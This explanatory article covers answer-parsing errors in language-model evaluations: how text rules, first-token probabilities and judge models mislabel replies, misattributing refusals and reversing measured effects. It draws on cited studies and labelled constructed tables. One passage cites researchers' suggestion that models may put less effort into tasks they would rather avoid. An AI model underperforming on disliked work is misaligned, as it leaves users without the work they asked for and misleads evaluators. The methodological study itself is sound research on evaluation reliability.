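# Answer-parsing errors in language-model evaluations: misattributed refusals and reversed effects

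## From a model's reply to a measured result

In an evaluation of a language model, researchers give the model a set of prompts and turn what it writes into numbers. Some evaluations measure skill, such as the share of science questions a model answers correctly. Others measure dispositions, such as whether a model will carry out a harmful request or which of two tasks it chooses. Many evaluations let the model reply in free text. A program called a parser then takes each reply, meaning the full text the model produces for one prompt (also known as a completion), and converts it into a label that can be counted, such as "correct", "refused" or "chose task A".

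An answer-parsing error is a label that does not match the model's reply. A few such errors spread evenly over an experiment mostly make its result less clear. But when they are more common for one model or one arm of the experiment, a difference in parsing appears in the results as a difference in behaviour.

### One reply, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether adding a sentence to the prompt makes a model less willing to take on questionable work. Each prompt asks the model to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. Task A is questionable, such as writing fake customer reviews, and task B is ordinary, such as sorting a list of words. Half of the prompts include the extra sentence (the treatment condition), and the other half do not (the control condition).

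In one trial, the model writes "B" on the first line and a sorted list beneath it. The parser finds a single letter on the first line and stores the label "chose task B". After all the trials, a script calculates the share of trials in each condition labelled "chose task A". The measured effect is the treatment share minus the control share.

Once the parser has labeled the replies, the averages, the difference between them, and the error bars depend only on the labels. The error bars usually account for sampling variation but not for wrong labels. To find out whether a label is wrong, someone has to go back to the text, and the usual reference is a hand label, which a person assigns after reading the whole reply.

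Researchers need a parser because models don't always keep to the requested format. A model can express the same choice as "B", as "Task B" in bold type, or as "I'd rather do the second one", and there are often too many replies for researchers to read. For example, *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) had 345,600 replies to multiple-choice questions to label.

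Most parsers work in one of three ways. The first uses text rules to search the reply for fixed patterns. The rules in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) look for a choice tag. If there is none, they look for the last mention of "Option A" or "Option B", and if that is missing too, for a lone letter at the end. The second reads the probability of the first token (a word or a piece of one) instead of the written reply. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can compare "A" with "B" at the point where the answer should begin. The third uses another language model, called a judge, to label the reply. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), GPT-4o-mini sorts replies to moral dilemmas into A, B, "Equal" and "Depends".

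The choice of measure can affect the finding. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, inserted sentences into the descriptions of candidate answers and measured how far each edit moved a model's choice, using both the free-text reply and the probability of a single letter. The two measures showed effects in the same direction in all six comparisons that varied the sentence's content, but in opposite directions in four of the six that varied its position. Rastogi tested three explanations and found support for none of them.

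### The task-choice trial

The constructed experiment above uses task-choice trials, in which a prompt shows a model two tasks and asks it to pick one and carry it out. Researchers use these trials to study preferences, in the thin sense of stable dispositions to choose one sort of task over another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports such trials on twenty models from ten providers. In its experiment on tedious work, the two options were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. The prompt gave the number of items in each task, followed by the instructions "Pick one task to complete." and "Respond with your choice (A or B) on the first line". The model was then to do the task it had chosen. Based on one letter per trial, the study found that, at matched output length, models tended to take the short version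 more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative.

Wang and colleagues have the model do the task it chooses, because merely stating a preference has no consequences. People's stated preferences differ systematically from those revealed by their choices, and the researchers suspect that the same may be true of AI systems. Their approach resembles that of behavioural economists, who design experiments in which participants do best by choosing what they really want. For one set of longer, occupational tasks, they cut off each reply at 300 tokens to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose. Sorting eighty words may well not burden a language model as it would a person, but the design still lets the researchers observe the model acting on its choice.

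It also makes the replies harder to parse, because a reply now contains both a letter and a piece of work, and the two may not match. For example, a model may write "A" and then decline to do task A, or object to both tasks, or do a little of each. A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the prompt asked, in whole or in part. A hedged reply commits to no single option, or commits to one and then withdraws it. A no-choice reply, such as a full refusal, gives no proper basis for recording any choice.

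Refusals are expected whenever the tasks include harmful requests, and some studies include such requests on purpose. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, drew 6,000 tasks from five sources, including a benchmark of prompts that tend to make models refuse or leave the conversation. The three least-preferred tasks they list for the default assistant are all harmful requests. How the parser treats a refusal probably affects the ranking of such tasks more than that of any others.

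In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) reused the prompt from Wang and colleagues but read the choice from the first-token probabilities of the two letters. They ran every pair in both orders. They take this measurement before the model begins the task itself, so a refusal later in the reply cannot change it.

### From many choices to one score per task

A study with many tasks produces thousands of pairwise choices, and researchers often condense them into one number per task, its utility μ. They assume that the appeal of a task varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around μ, and that the model picks whichever task comes out higher at that moment. A fitting program then finds the values of μ under which the observed choices are most probable, using

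P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μA − μB),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities split the choices evenly. A lead of one unit gives the better-liked task about 84% of them, and a lead of two units about 98%.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. Papers often divide the difference by σ√2, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does in fitting 500 items to 12,500 comparisons. If each task's appeal varies independently with standard deviation σ, the difference between two of them has standard deviation σ√2, and measuring utility in units of σ√2 gives the shorter form. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every μ doesn't change the differences. Kumar and colleagues let the model opt out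 and set the utility of opting out at zero.

The closely related Bradley–Terry model replaces Φ with a logistic curve. Wang and colleagues fit that version and add a term for position, since some models favour whichever option comes first (or second) regardless of its content. For Llama 3.3 70B on the occupational tasks, the position effect corresponded to odds of about 257 to 1 in favour of the first option.

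No such term corrects for the parser's errors. The fit treats every label as correct, so a refusal that the parser has credited to task A counts as a win for task A and raises μA. The usual checks on a fit don't offer much protection either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests its utilities on comparisons left out of the fitting and requires them to predict more than 85% of those choices, which all 28 of its fits do. This is a sensible test of whether the choices are consistent, but a parser that makes the same mistake whenever a certain task appears will also make it in the left-out comparisons, and the utilities will predict those mistaken labels.

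### Wrong answers and wrong labels

A low score on a test of skill can mean that the model answered wrongly or that the parser missed a correct answer. Kumar and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared Qwen3-32B with copies they had trained further on documents about AI users. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they counted a reply as incorrect whenever the parser could not extract an answer. This happened in 25.3% of the original model's replies and in only 3.0% to 10.6% of those from the retrained copies. The original model scored lower, but they warn against taking this as a sign that the further training improved scientific reasoning.

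This is a case of differential error, meaning that the parser's error rate differs between the conditions or models being compared. The same scoring rule does less harm when failures are rare and evenly spread. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* also scores a reply as incorrect if no option can be extracted from it, but such replies make up 1.5% of the total, and their share stays between 0.9% and 2.3% across question languages.

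Evaluators can count the replies in which a parser finds no answer, and these failures can be very common. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tabulates them for parsers built on regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. For the 8B Llama-3 model, the failure rate is 0.1% on one benchmark of school science questions and 25.2% on GPQA. A failure count does not show why the parser failed. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found high rates for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 2 13B, but for different reasons. Claude declined on ethical grounds to judge a person. Llama mostly did give an opinion, but in a long explanation that contained both of the keywords the parser had to choose between, "good" and "bad".

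A misattribution is hard to notice because the parser returns a valid label, but for an option the model did not choose. The same kind of error can affect numerical ratings, and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* documents an example. Its parser took the last number in a chat model's reply as the rating. One model, grok-4.3, sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so on 25 of 2,400 trials the parser recorded a later number, sometimes with the opposite sign. A range check would have caught the values outside the permitted scale, but 14 of the 25 fell within it, and the researchers found those only when they extracted the ratings again from the stored replies.

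That was about 1% of the trials. Rastogi found a parsing rule that, in 17.1% of the replies that could be adjudicated, returned the option the model had just rejected. If left uncorrected, this error would have raised the number of statistically supported contrasts in the study from four to six.

A high extraction rate is weak evidence of a good parser, because a misattributed reply counts as a successful extraction. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports both an extraction rate of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.9% for a hand-checked sample of 500 replies. Many evaluations report only the extraction rate. Some designs reduce the risk of misattribution. *JudgeSense* (2026) puts any reply that its parser cannot map to a permitted label in a separate category and preserves the text, rather than assigning the nearest label.

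### A constructed example

The constructed experiment, with a questionable task A and an ordinary task B, has 100 trials in each condition. Its counts are invented and represent what a careful person would record after reading every reply in full.

| Hand label (constructed data) | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose task A (questionable) | 50 | 20 |
| Chose task B (ordinary) | 40 | 35 |
| Refused | 10 | 45 |
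| Total | 100 | 100 |

All 55 refusals in the example read "I can't help with Task A." They are no-choice replies, but some parsers record them as choices of task A because they contain the task's name. Because the number of refusals differs so much between the conditions, these errors reverse the measured effect.

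## How text-matching rules return the wrong answer

A text rule matches a pattern regardless of the surrounding words, so "Task A" counts the same whether the model is choosing the task, describing it or turning it down. This fault affects the refusals in the constructed example, and also replies in which the model makes a clear choice.

### Five common rules

The table lists five common rules, each with one invented reply that the rule labels correctly and one that it labels incorrectly. In every reply, the model chooses task B (sorting a list of words) over task A (writing fake reviews).

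| Rule | Pseudocode | Correctly labelled B (constructed) | Wrongly labelled A (constructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option mentioned | `label = first "Task A" or "Task B"` | "Task B. Apple, banana, cherry." | "Task A means faking reviews, so I'll do Task B." |
| Last option mentioned | `label = last "Task A" or "Task B"` | "Task A means faking reviews, so I'll do Task B." | "I'll do Task B, because I don't like the look of Task A." |
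| Required phrase | `label = letter after "the answer is"` | "Both are quick, but the answer is B." | "You might think the answer is A, but I'd go with B." |
| Keyword search | `if "review" in reply: A; else if "sort" in reply: B` | "Here are the words, sorted: apple, banana, cherry." | "I won't review something I haven't used. Sorted words: apple, banana, cherry." |
| Chain of fallbacks | `letter alone on line 1; else letter after "the answer is"; else last standalone A or B` | "B", with the sorted list on the next line | "I'll sort the words. A quick job: apple, banana, cherry." |

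Rules based on position work only if the model gives its choice and its reasons in the expected order. A first-mention rule suits models that answer before explaining, and a last-mention rule suits models that explain first. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* uses a last-mention rule for chat models but not for a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. For the base model, the parser takes the first token if it is A or B, and otherwise the first mention of an option. This is probably sensible, since a base model may well keep writing after it has answered. But the order can also vary between replies from the same model. For example, grok-4.3 sometimes put its rating before the explanation.

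Requiring an exact phrase before the answer gives some protection against misattribution, because most passing mentions of an option don't follow that phrase. More often, a parser with this rule fails by finding no answer at all. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) compares a strict parser, which accepts only the exact requested form ("Answer: A"), with one that tolerates small variations in the wording around the label. The researchers used the tolerant parser for their main results because the strict one can discard clear replies. Both parsers require the label to be one of the options shown or "ABSTAIN", so neither accepts a free-form answer.

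Keyword search fails when a reply contains the words for both labels, as Llama 2 13B's explanations did in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. The parser in that study reads only the first non-empty paragraph, which excludes much of the later discussion, and checks whether it contains "good" without "bad". Excluding "bad" is better than searching for "good" alone, but a verdict of "not good" would still pass. A keyword search can also match part of a longer word. In *No Usable "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a search for "CORRECT" also matched every "INCORRECT".

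A chain of fallbacks tries several rules in order and stops at the first one that finds a match. The parser in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) works this way. For multiple-choice questions, it searches for a letter in a typeset box, then for a phrase such as "final answer is X", then for a letter on a line of its own, and finally for a letter at the end of the reply. For numerical questions, the final rule takes the last number anywhere in the reply. If every rule fails, the researchers leave that reply out of the labelled data.

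The loosest rule in a chain handles only the replies that the stricter rules couldn't read. These are likely to be the oddest replies, so a parser can do well overall and still make many mistakes with its loosest rule. Researchers can check for this by storing the name of the rule that produced each label, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* did for one set of choice trials. They can also remove the loosest rule and repeat the analysis, as an audit in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) did.

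### When a rejected option becomes the recorded choice

Rastogi's study shows how such a fault can change a set of findings. It concerns contrastive rejections, in which a model explains its choice by naming something a rival option lacks. If a model rejected a candidate because the candidate's profile gave no date of death, adding one should make the model more likely to choose that candidate.

To test this, Rastogi uses questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, each of which comes with several candidate answers and a short profile of each candidate. The model picks a candidate, then names one it ruled out and says what was missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then asks the question again under five conditions. The first leaves the prompt unchanged. The second adds a sentence stating the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile, and the third instead adds an irrelevant sentence of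 about the same length. The fourth and fifth add these same sentences to the profile of a third candidate that the model never mentioned.

The inserted fact doesn't have to be true of the candidate, because the only problem stated in the model's response was that the profile left it out. The models always output the most probable next token, so an unchanged prompt should produce the same choice, and it did on all 1,264 items.

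Rastogi measured how often each edit moved the model's choice to the edited candidate. Comparing the two sentences in the same profile measures the effect of content, and comparing the same sentence in two profiles measures the effect of location, which gives four comparisons. Rastogi made them in three parts of the study. The first part used three open models and four options, the second used three other models and four options, and the third used the first three models and six options.

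In one six-option item, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose option E, *Nootrukku Nooru*, and said it had ruled out option A, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving 2010 as the year of death, the model switched to A. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season, the model stayed with E. Its reply began with "E) Nootrukku Nooru" and then ruled out A again, but the original parser recorded this reply as a choice of A.

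The parser had therefore recorded a switch to the edited candidate in a control condition where the model hadn't changed its choice. Such errors are particularly harmful here because models in this study have a reason to mention the candidate they reject, and in two of the four edited conditions that is also the candidate whose profile has changed. Misread rejections would then look like the effect Rastogi was trying to measure. They would presumably be less common when the third candidate's profile was edited, since the models had less reason to mention that candidate, and the error rate would then also differ between conditions.

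The parser returned a rejected option in 17.1% of adjudicable replies, which presumably means those in which the reference rule could settle the choice. Rastogi found two other defects in it:

- The parser recognised only four option letters, although one part of the study had six. Widening the range made 134 of the 155 unreadable replies in that part readable.
- When a model repeated the title of its chosen option, the parser could lose a final bracketed phrase such as "(1921 film)". This happened in 21 of 2,960 adjudicable replies, or 16.2% of the 130 in which it could have happened.

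Rastogi presents the film example as a case of the parser returning a rejected option, but the narrow letter range may also have contributed to the error, because it covers only four letters and so excludes E.

Rastogi checked the repaired parser against a separately written rule that served as the ground truth. The two agreed on all 10,038 rows, and the repair introduced no new errors in the tests. This is strong evidence that the parser now does what Rastogi intended. But the ground truth was also a text rule, so the comparison could miss mistakes that both rules make. A sample of hand labels would help catch them.

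After the repair, four of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant, down from six. Rastogi applied a Holm correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests. The results were sensitive to labelling because they depended on few items. In the first part of the study, for example, out of about 380 items, 25 switched only when the rejected candidate's profile gained the missing fact, and 7 switched only when it gained the irrelevant sentence. A parser that misreads roughly one reply in six can easily add or remove a few such switches.

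Rastogi also found five defects outside the choice parser. Two came from matching characters inside longer words. A rule for identifying facts about parentage matched "son" in "person" and "Johnson", and misclassified 112 of the 127 items it labelled as parentage. A rule for dates of death accepted "studied" followed by a year, because "studied" contains "died". This affected only 6 of 648 sentences in each of the two conditions that used them.

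Another rule was supposed to exclude inserted sentences that named a different candidate, but it recognised only exact full titles, so it missed such mentions in 28.0% of the relevant sentences and 4.3% of the irrelevant ones. A check on sentence length could never fail, because the program that selected the sentences already minimised the difference being checked. In 15.7% of the items, the model had only ranked the rival below its choice, without saying that anything was missing from the profile.

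Correcting these five defects would have required new model replies, so Rastogi estimated their effects from the existing data. Leaving out the items in which the model merely ranked the rival lower would remove one of the four surviving results. The missed mentions of other candidates seem to have worked in the opposite direction. Where neither sentence named another candidate, the odds ratio for the main content comparison rose from 3.14 to 4.75. (In this design, the odds ratio is the number of items that switched only with the relevant sentence divided by the number that switched only with the irrelevant one.)

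The written choices and the letter probabilities still disagreed after the parser was repaired. With six options, 36 items switched only when the irrelevant sentence was in the rejected candidate's profile, and 9 only when it was in the third candidate's. The average change in probability was slightly in the opposite direction. The probabilities were also incomplete, which makes them a poor substitute for a parser here. For one model, Rastogi could read the probability of every option letter in only 55.4% of replies with four options and 32.8% with six. For the one reasoning model, this failed on all 425 rows because its first token always opened a block of reasoning.

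### Failure rates vary by model and benchmark

A rule that works for one model can fail for another in the same family. *BERT-as-a-Judge* asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and used a regular expression to find it. The table gives, for six of the models, the percentage of replies in which the expression found no answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark, like GPQA. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

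| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

Larger models do not reliably have lower failure rates. Llama-3 70B has a lower failure rate than the 8B model on both multiple-choice benchmarks but a much higher one on both sets of maths problems. On MATH, these failures alone lowered the 70B model's measured accuracy by 71.5 percentage points. Comparing the two models' MATH scores would therefore mostly show how often each wrote the expected phrase.

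An answer can be right even if it lacks the phrase the rule looks for. In one example, a passage introduced a psychological method called Identity Structure Analysis, and the question asked what "ISA" was. Llama-3 1B gave the full name and a reasonable explanation but never wrote "Final answer:", so the rule found nothing to score.

Scores can also be inaccurate when the failure rate is low. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B's measured accuracy was 23.8 points too low. Missing answers accounted for 0.5 of those points, and the other 23.3 were lost when the program compared the extracted text with the reference answer. On average, this moved the model down about 18 places in a ranking of the 36 models.

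On a MATH problem, Falcon-3 7B correctly answered 45 but put the number inside typesetting commands. The program extracted the answer but failed to match it to the reference answer. Another language model labelled the replies to determine the true accuracies in these comparisons. It agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 checked replies, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

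Evaluators could ask for a stricter format, but this can change the behaviour they want to measure. When the researchers told models to write only the final-answer line, average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could no longer work through the problem first. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 62.0% to 59.4%. A strict format may therefore have little effect when a model only has to name its preferred task, but it would prevent the model from also doing the task in the same reply.

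### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so text-matching rules have many more chances to match an answer mentioned only in passing. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of extraction rule affects the scores of five open reasoning models.

The researchers adapted two rules from lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source toolkit. Strict-match requires a phrase such as "The answer is", and flexible-extract matches a bracketed option letter near the end of the text. They then wrote a broader version of each. Answer-is-correct accepts many more phrasings, and last-extract takes the last single capital letter. A fifth rule, instructed-format, adds an instruction to the prompt asking for the answer in a set field.

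The researchers adapted the rules to numbers for GSM8K, where last-extract was useless. The table shows the resulting accuracy, in per cent, for four of the models.

| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-match | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flexible-extract | 33.3 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Answer-is-correct | 89.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Instructed-format | 93.5 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |

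Qwen3-32B scores 52 points below R1-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, with flexible-extract, but 6 points above it with answer-is-correct. The scores under strict-match are near zero because the study counts a reply as wrong when the rule finds no answer, not because these models are unable to do school arithmetic.

Multiple-choice scores also depend heavily on the matching rule. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with strict-match, 68.4% with answer-is-correct and 72.1% with the toolkit's own rule for that benchmark. Jo and colleagues had tuned their rules for the original MMLU, where every question has four options, so some of the loss may come from using them on questions with a different number of options. But the rule also affected rankings on the original MMLU, where strict-match put the 8B version first among the three Qwen3 models and answer-is-correct put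 the 14B version first.

Text-matching rules can return different results for the same reply. In one case, Qwen3-32B put the text of its chosen option in a typeset box, without the option's letter. Strict-match found nothing. Answer-is-correct took an answer from the earlier reasoning instead of the conclusion, and instructed-format returned the option's text where the scoring needed a letter. Last-extract returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option's text. Only flexible-extract returned the right letter.

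Another weakness of the pattern printed for last-extract is that it requires a character that is neither a letter nor a digit on each side of the capital. If a reply ended with a bare "C", the pattern would miss that letter and return the previous standalone capital, if there was one. The result would be a valid label for an option the model may have considered and rejected.

Some replies contain no final answer. Jo and colleagues limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of replies, depending on the model, stopped before the reasoning was complete. For each model, they then applied the rule that had worked best on its replies overall to the unfinished ones. With answer-is-correct, 55.3% of R1-Qwen3-8B's unfinished replies yielded no answer. With last-extract, 4.4% of Qwen3-8B's yielded no answer and 53.6% yielded a wrong one. The comparison is rough because the models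 differ, but a rule that accepts any capital letter will usually match one in a long piece of reasoning, even if the model has not reached a conclusion.

When a question asks which statement is *not* correct, a rule that searches for phrases such as "the correct answer is" may pick up a true statement that the model mentioned while looking for the false one.

Differences in extraction may partly explain why published scores are hard to reproduce, but prompts matter too. The published score for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro was 79.8%, but Jo and colleagues obtained 63.0% with the publisher's extraction rules. They suggest that more detailed prompts raised the published score.

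The researchers propose asking the model again. They give it the original question and its earlier output, followed by "Answer:", and read the short reply or compare the probabilities of the option letters. On MMLU, this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best text rule for each model. The researchers also read a sample of 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed, and the regenerated answer matched their reading far more often than the text rule's answer did.

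This approach requires an extra model call, and the researchers acknowledge that the new answer sometimes differs from one the model had stated explicitly. That may be acceptable in a knowledge test, which aims to find out what the model can answer. It is a more serious drawback in a task-choice trial, because the second reply is a new choice and may not match the task the model carried out.

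## How refusals and hedged replies are credited to a task

In Rastogi's film example, the model chose one option and the parser returned another. A refusal is harder to label because it may contain no choice, but a parser that must return A or B will still return one of them.

### Replies without a clean choice

Suppose task A in the constructed experiment is "Write a fake customer review for a hotel" and task B is "Sort these words: cherry, apple, banana". The prompt asks the model to put A or B alone on the first line and then do that task. The table contains one clean choice and seven other replies, all invented. Its last three columns show what a person would record after reading the whole reply.

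| Kind of reply | Reply (constructed) | Label written | Task attempted | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean choice of B | "B", then "Apple, banana, cherry." | B | B | B |
| Refuses both tasks | "I'd rather not do Task A or Task B." | None | None | None |
| Refuses A and stops | "I can't help with Task A. I won't write a fake customer review." | None | None | None |
| Refuses A and does B | "I won't write a fake customer review for a hotel, so Task A is out. Apple, banana, cherry." | None | B | B |
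| Writes "A" and then declines | "A", then "On reflection, I can't write this." | A | None | None |
| Starts A and breaks off | "A", then "This hotel was spotless and the staff were... I'd rather stop here." | A | A | None |
| Does both tasks | "I'll do Task A and Task B. Lovely hotel, five stars! Apple, banana, cherry." | None | Both | Both |
| Asks a question | "Is the customer review in Task A for a real hotel?" | None | None | None |

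When a reply refuses task A and stops, the fact that only task B is left doesn't justify recording the reply as a choice of B. The model could have done B and didn't. It might have refused B as well, or it might have rejected the whole prompt because of a problem with one part.

The model's question is neither a refusal nor a choice. In a longer conversation, the user could answer it and the model might then write the review, but a one-reply trial ends before the user can answer.

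Researchers also need to know why a reply broke off. In the constructed example, the model writes that it would rather stop. A reply can also end mid-sentence because it reached a length limit, which is not evidence of whether the model was willing to continue. Researchers can distinguish the two cases if they store the reason generation ended along with the text.

Some replies are hard to classify as refusals or attempts. A model asked for a fake review may write one under the heading "fictional example", or offer tips for writing an honest review instead. Researchers should define whether such replies count as attempts at task A before they know which condition the replies come from. Otherwise, they may choose the definition that suits their hypothesis.

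### Label, attempt and completion

The label is the option the model names when asked, the attempt is the task it starts, and completion means it delivers the work. When the choice is clean, the model names, starts and completes the same task.

A model sometimes writes "A" and then declines task A. A study of which label the model writes should count this reply as a choice of A, a study of which task it attempts should count no choice, and a study of completed work should record that the model produced nothing. Whether it is a misattribution to record the reply as "chose task A" therefore depends on what the researchers set out to measure.

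A safety evaluation of whether a model will produce fake reviews needs to measure attempts or completed work, because writing the letter "A" does no harm. The right measure is less obvious for a study of preferences. In Wang and colleagues' design, a choice has consequences only if the model goes on to do the work. If a model writes "A" and then declines the work, its label is therefore closer to a stated preference than to a revealed one.

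Some studies ask for a preference more directly. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* begins its question with "Would you rather complete", and one of its two response formats allows up to 1,000 tokens of free text. A model can answer such a question fully without doing either task, so the label is the natural measure. The study also asks models to choose between two sequences of tasks. A model could then partially refuse in another way, by accepting the first task in a sequence and objecting to the second.

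Completion is the hardest of the three to observe. Wang and colleagues limited responses on their occupational tasks to 300 tokens, which is usually enough to show which task the model started but not whether it would have finished. The limit would also cut off any later refusal, and a model that opened with a long plan might reach the limit before starting the work itself.

Completion is easier to check in the study's experiment on tedious work, because the prompt fixes the number of items. If a model chooses to convert 80 temperatures and returns 20, it has attempted the task but not completed it. Such replies could also shift the output length at which the study compares tedious and creative tasks. The study takes this length from the average number of tokens in replies to the shorter version, and replies that stopped early would lower that average.

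Wang and colleagues suggest that models may put less effort into tasks they would rather avoid, so a study of completion may need to grade the quality of the work as well as check that the model finished it.

### The same replies under four parsers

Four simple parsers give very different labels to the constructed replies:

- The opening-label rule returns A or B if that letter stands alone on the first line. Otherwise it returns no label.
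- The mention rule returns whichever of "Task A" and "Task B" comes first in the reply.
- The similarity rule compares the reply with the text of each task. It counts how many of task A's content words (write, fake, customer, review, hotel) and task B's (sort, words, cherry, apple, banana) occur in the reply, and returns the task with more. A tie gives no label.
- The first-token reading compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply and returns the more probable letter.

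A model's first-token probabilities depend on the prompt and not on the reply, so they would be the same for every reply it gave to this prompt. The table therefore treats each reply as coming from a different model, and the probabilities are invented.

In the table, "wrong" marks a misattribution if the study measures which task the model attempted. "Label only" marks an entry that matches the letter the model wrote but not what it then did. The numbers in brackets are the counts of matching words for task A and task B.

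| Kind of reply | Opening label | Task mention | Similarity | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean choice of B | B | No label | B (0, 3) | B |
| Refuses both tasks | No label | A, wrong | No label (0, 0) | A, wrong |
| Refuses A and stops | No label | A, wrong | A, wrong (4, 0) | B, wrong |
| Refuses A and does B | No label | A, wrong | A, wrong (5, 3) | B |
| Writes "A" and then declines | A, label only | No label | A, label only (1, 0) | A, label only |
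| Starts A and breaks off | A | No label | A (1, 0) | A |
| Does both tasks | No label | A, wrong | B, wrong (1, 3) | A, wrong |
| Asks a question | No label | A, wrong | A, wrong (3, 0) | A, wrong |

The opening-label rule makes the fewest mistakes here because it usually returns nothing when the model doesn't follow the format. But it misses a real choice when the model refuses task A and does task B. It also depends on the letter being alone on the line. A looser version that accepted any reply with "A" as its first word would misread "A fake review could mislead travellers, so I won't write one" as a choice of task A.

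The mention rule is wrong in five of the eight rows, because models name tasks for many reasons besides choosing them. When a model refuses both tasks, it will probably name them in the prompt's order, so the rule returns A. If researchers randomise the order, this error falls on each task about half the time and looks like a preference for the first option. The position term in the model that Wang and colleagues fit would absorb some of the error.

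Randomising the order of the tasks does not help when the model refuses only one of them. The model names the task it objects to in either position, and the rule counts the refusal as a choice of that task. In a pair with one harmful and one harmless task, most of these false choices would go to the harmful task, which the model is less willing to do.

The similarity rule has a related weakness. A refusal tends to repeat the words of the task it rejects, because the model has to identify what it is declining and often explains why, whereas a completed task may repeat none of the prompt. In the reply that refuses task A and does task B, the model sorts the list correctly, but the reply contains five of task A's words and only three of task B's. Other tasks can produce even less overlap than sorting, where the answer consists of words from the prompt. The answer to a maths problem, for example,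 may be a single number that appears nowhere in the question.

Researchers could instead measure similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This would match paraphrases that word counting misses, but it would probably not solve the problem with refusals, because a refusal to write a fake hotel review is still about fake hotel reviews.

The similarity rule's errors also depend on how a model phrases its refusals. "I can't help with that." shares no content words with either task, so it gets no label. A longer explanation contains more of the rejected task's words and gets the label A. If two models refuse equally often but one explains its refusals, the rule will record more choices of task A for that model, a differential error caused only by style.

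The 55 refusals in the constructed experiment name task A without describing it. The mention rule would credit them all to task A, while the opening-label and similarity rules would leave them all unlabeled.

### Why a first-token reading always finds a choice

A first-token reading compares two letters and ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose that, for the model that refuses task A and stops, the first token is "A" with probability 0.01 and "B" with probability 0.04. The remaining 0.95 belongs to other tokens, mostly the "I" that opens a refusal. If researchers convert the two letter probabilities into a choice share, they get

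P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2.

The study would record an 80% to 20% preference for task B from a model that would almost always refuse. This figure may still be useful for learning which way the model leans when it does give a letter, but it would be wrong to report that the model chose task B.

Storing the total probability of the two letters would reveal this problem. Here the total is 0.05, so the comparison covers only a small part of what the model might have written. A high total is less informative, because a model may be almost certain to begin with "A" and still decline the task on the next line.

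Because "A" is also an English word, its probability may include replies that begin with the article, such as "A fake review could mislead travellers", depending on how the model divides text into tokens. The letter B has no comparable use, so this would bias the comparison towards the first option.

Kumar and colleagues include an opt-out among the permitted answers, so a model can refuse without appearing to prefer one of the two tasks. This works only if the model uses the opt-out, since a model that explains its objection in a sentence instead would still begin with some other token.

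### How often this happens

The replies and probabilities above are invented. They show how a refusal can be counted as a choice, but not how often this happens in real evaluations. Documented cases are hard to find. Gilg and colleagues, whose tasks include many that models tend to refuse, report no refusal credited to the wrong task.

The closest documented error is in Rastogi's parser, but in that case the model had also chosen another option, so the reply did contain a right answer.

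It is therefore uncertain whether misattributed refusals are rare or whether researchers seldom look for them.

### How recent studies record the choice

In a paper first posted in May 2026 and later revised, Gilg and colleagues plot refusals separately from choices. In several experiments they use steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it processes the prompt, to make one task more or less attractive to it. Their main measure is P(chose steered task | responded), the share of trials with a response in which the model picked the steered task.

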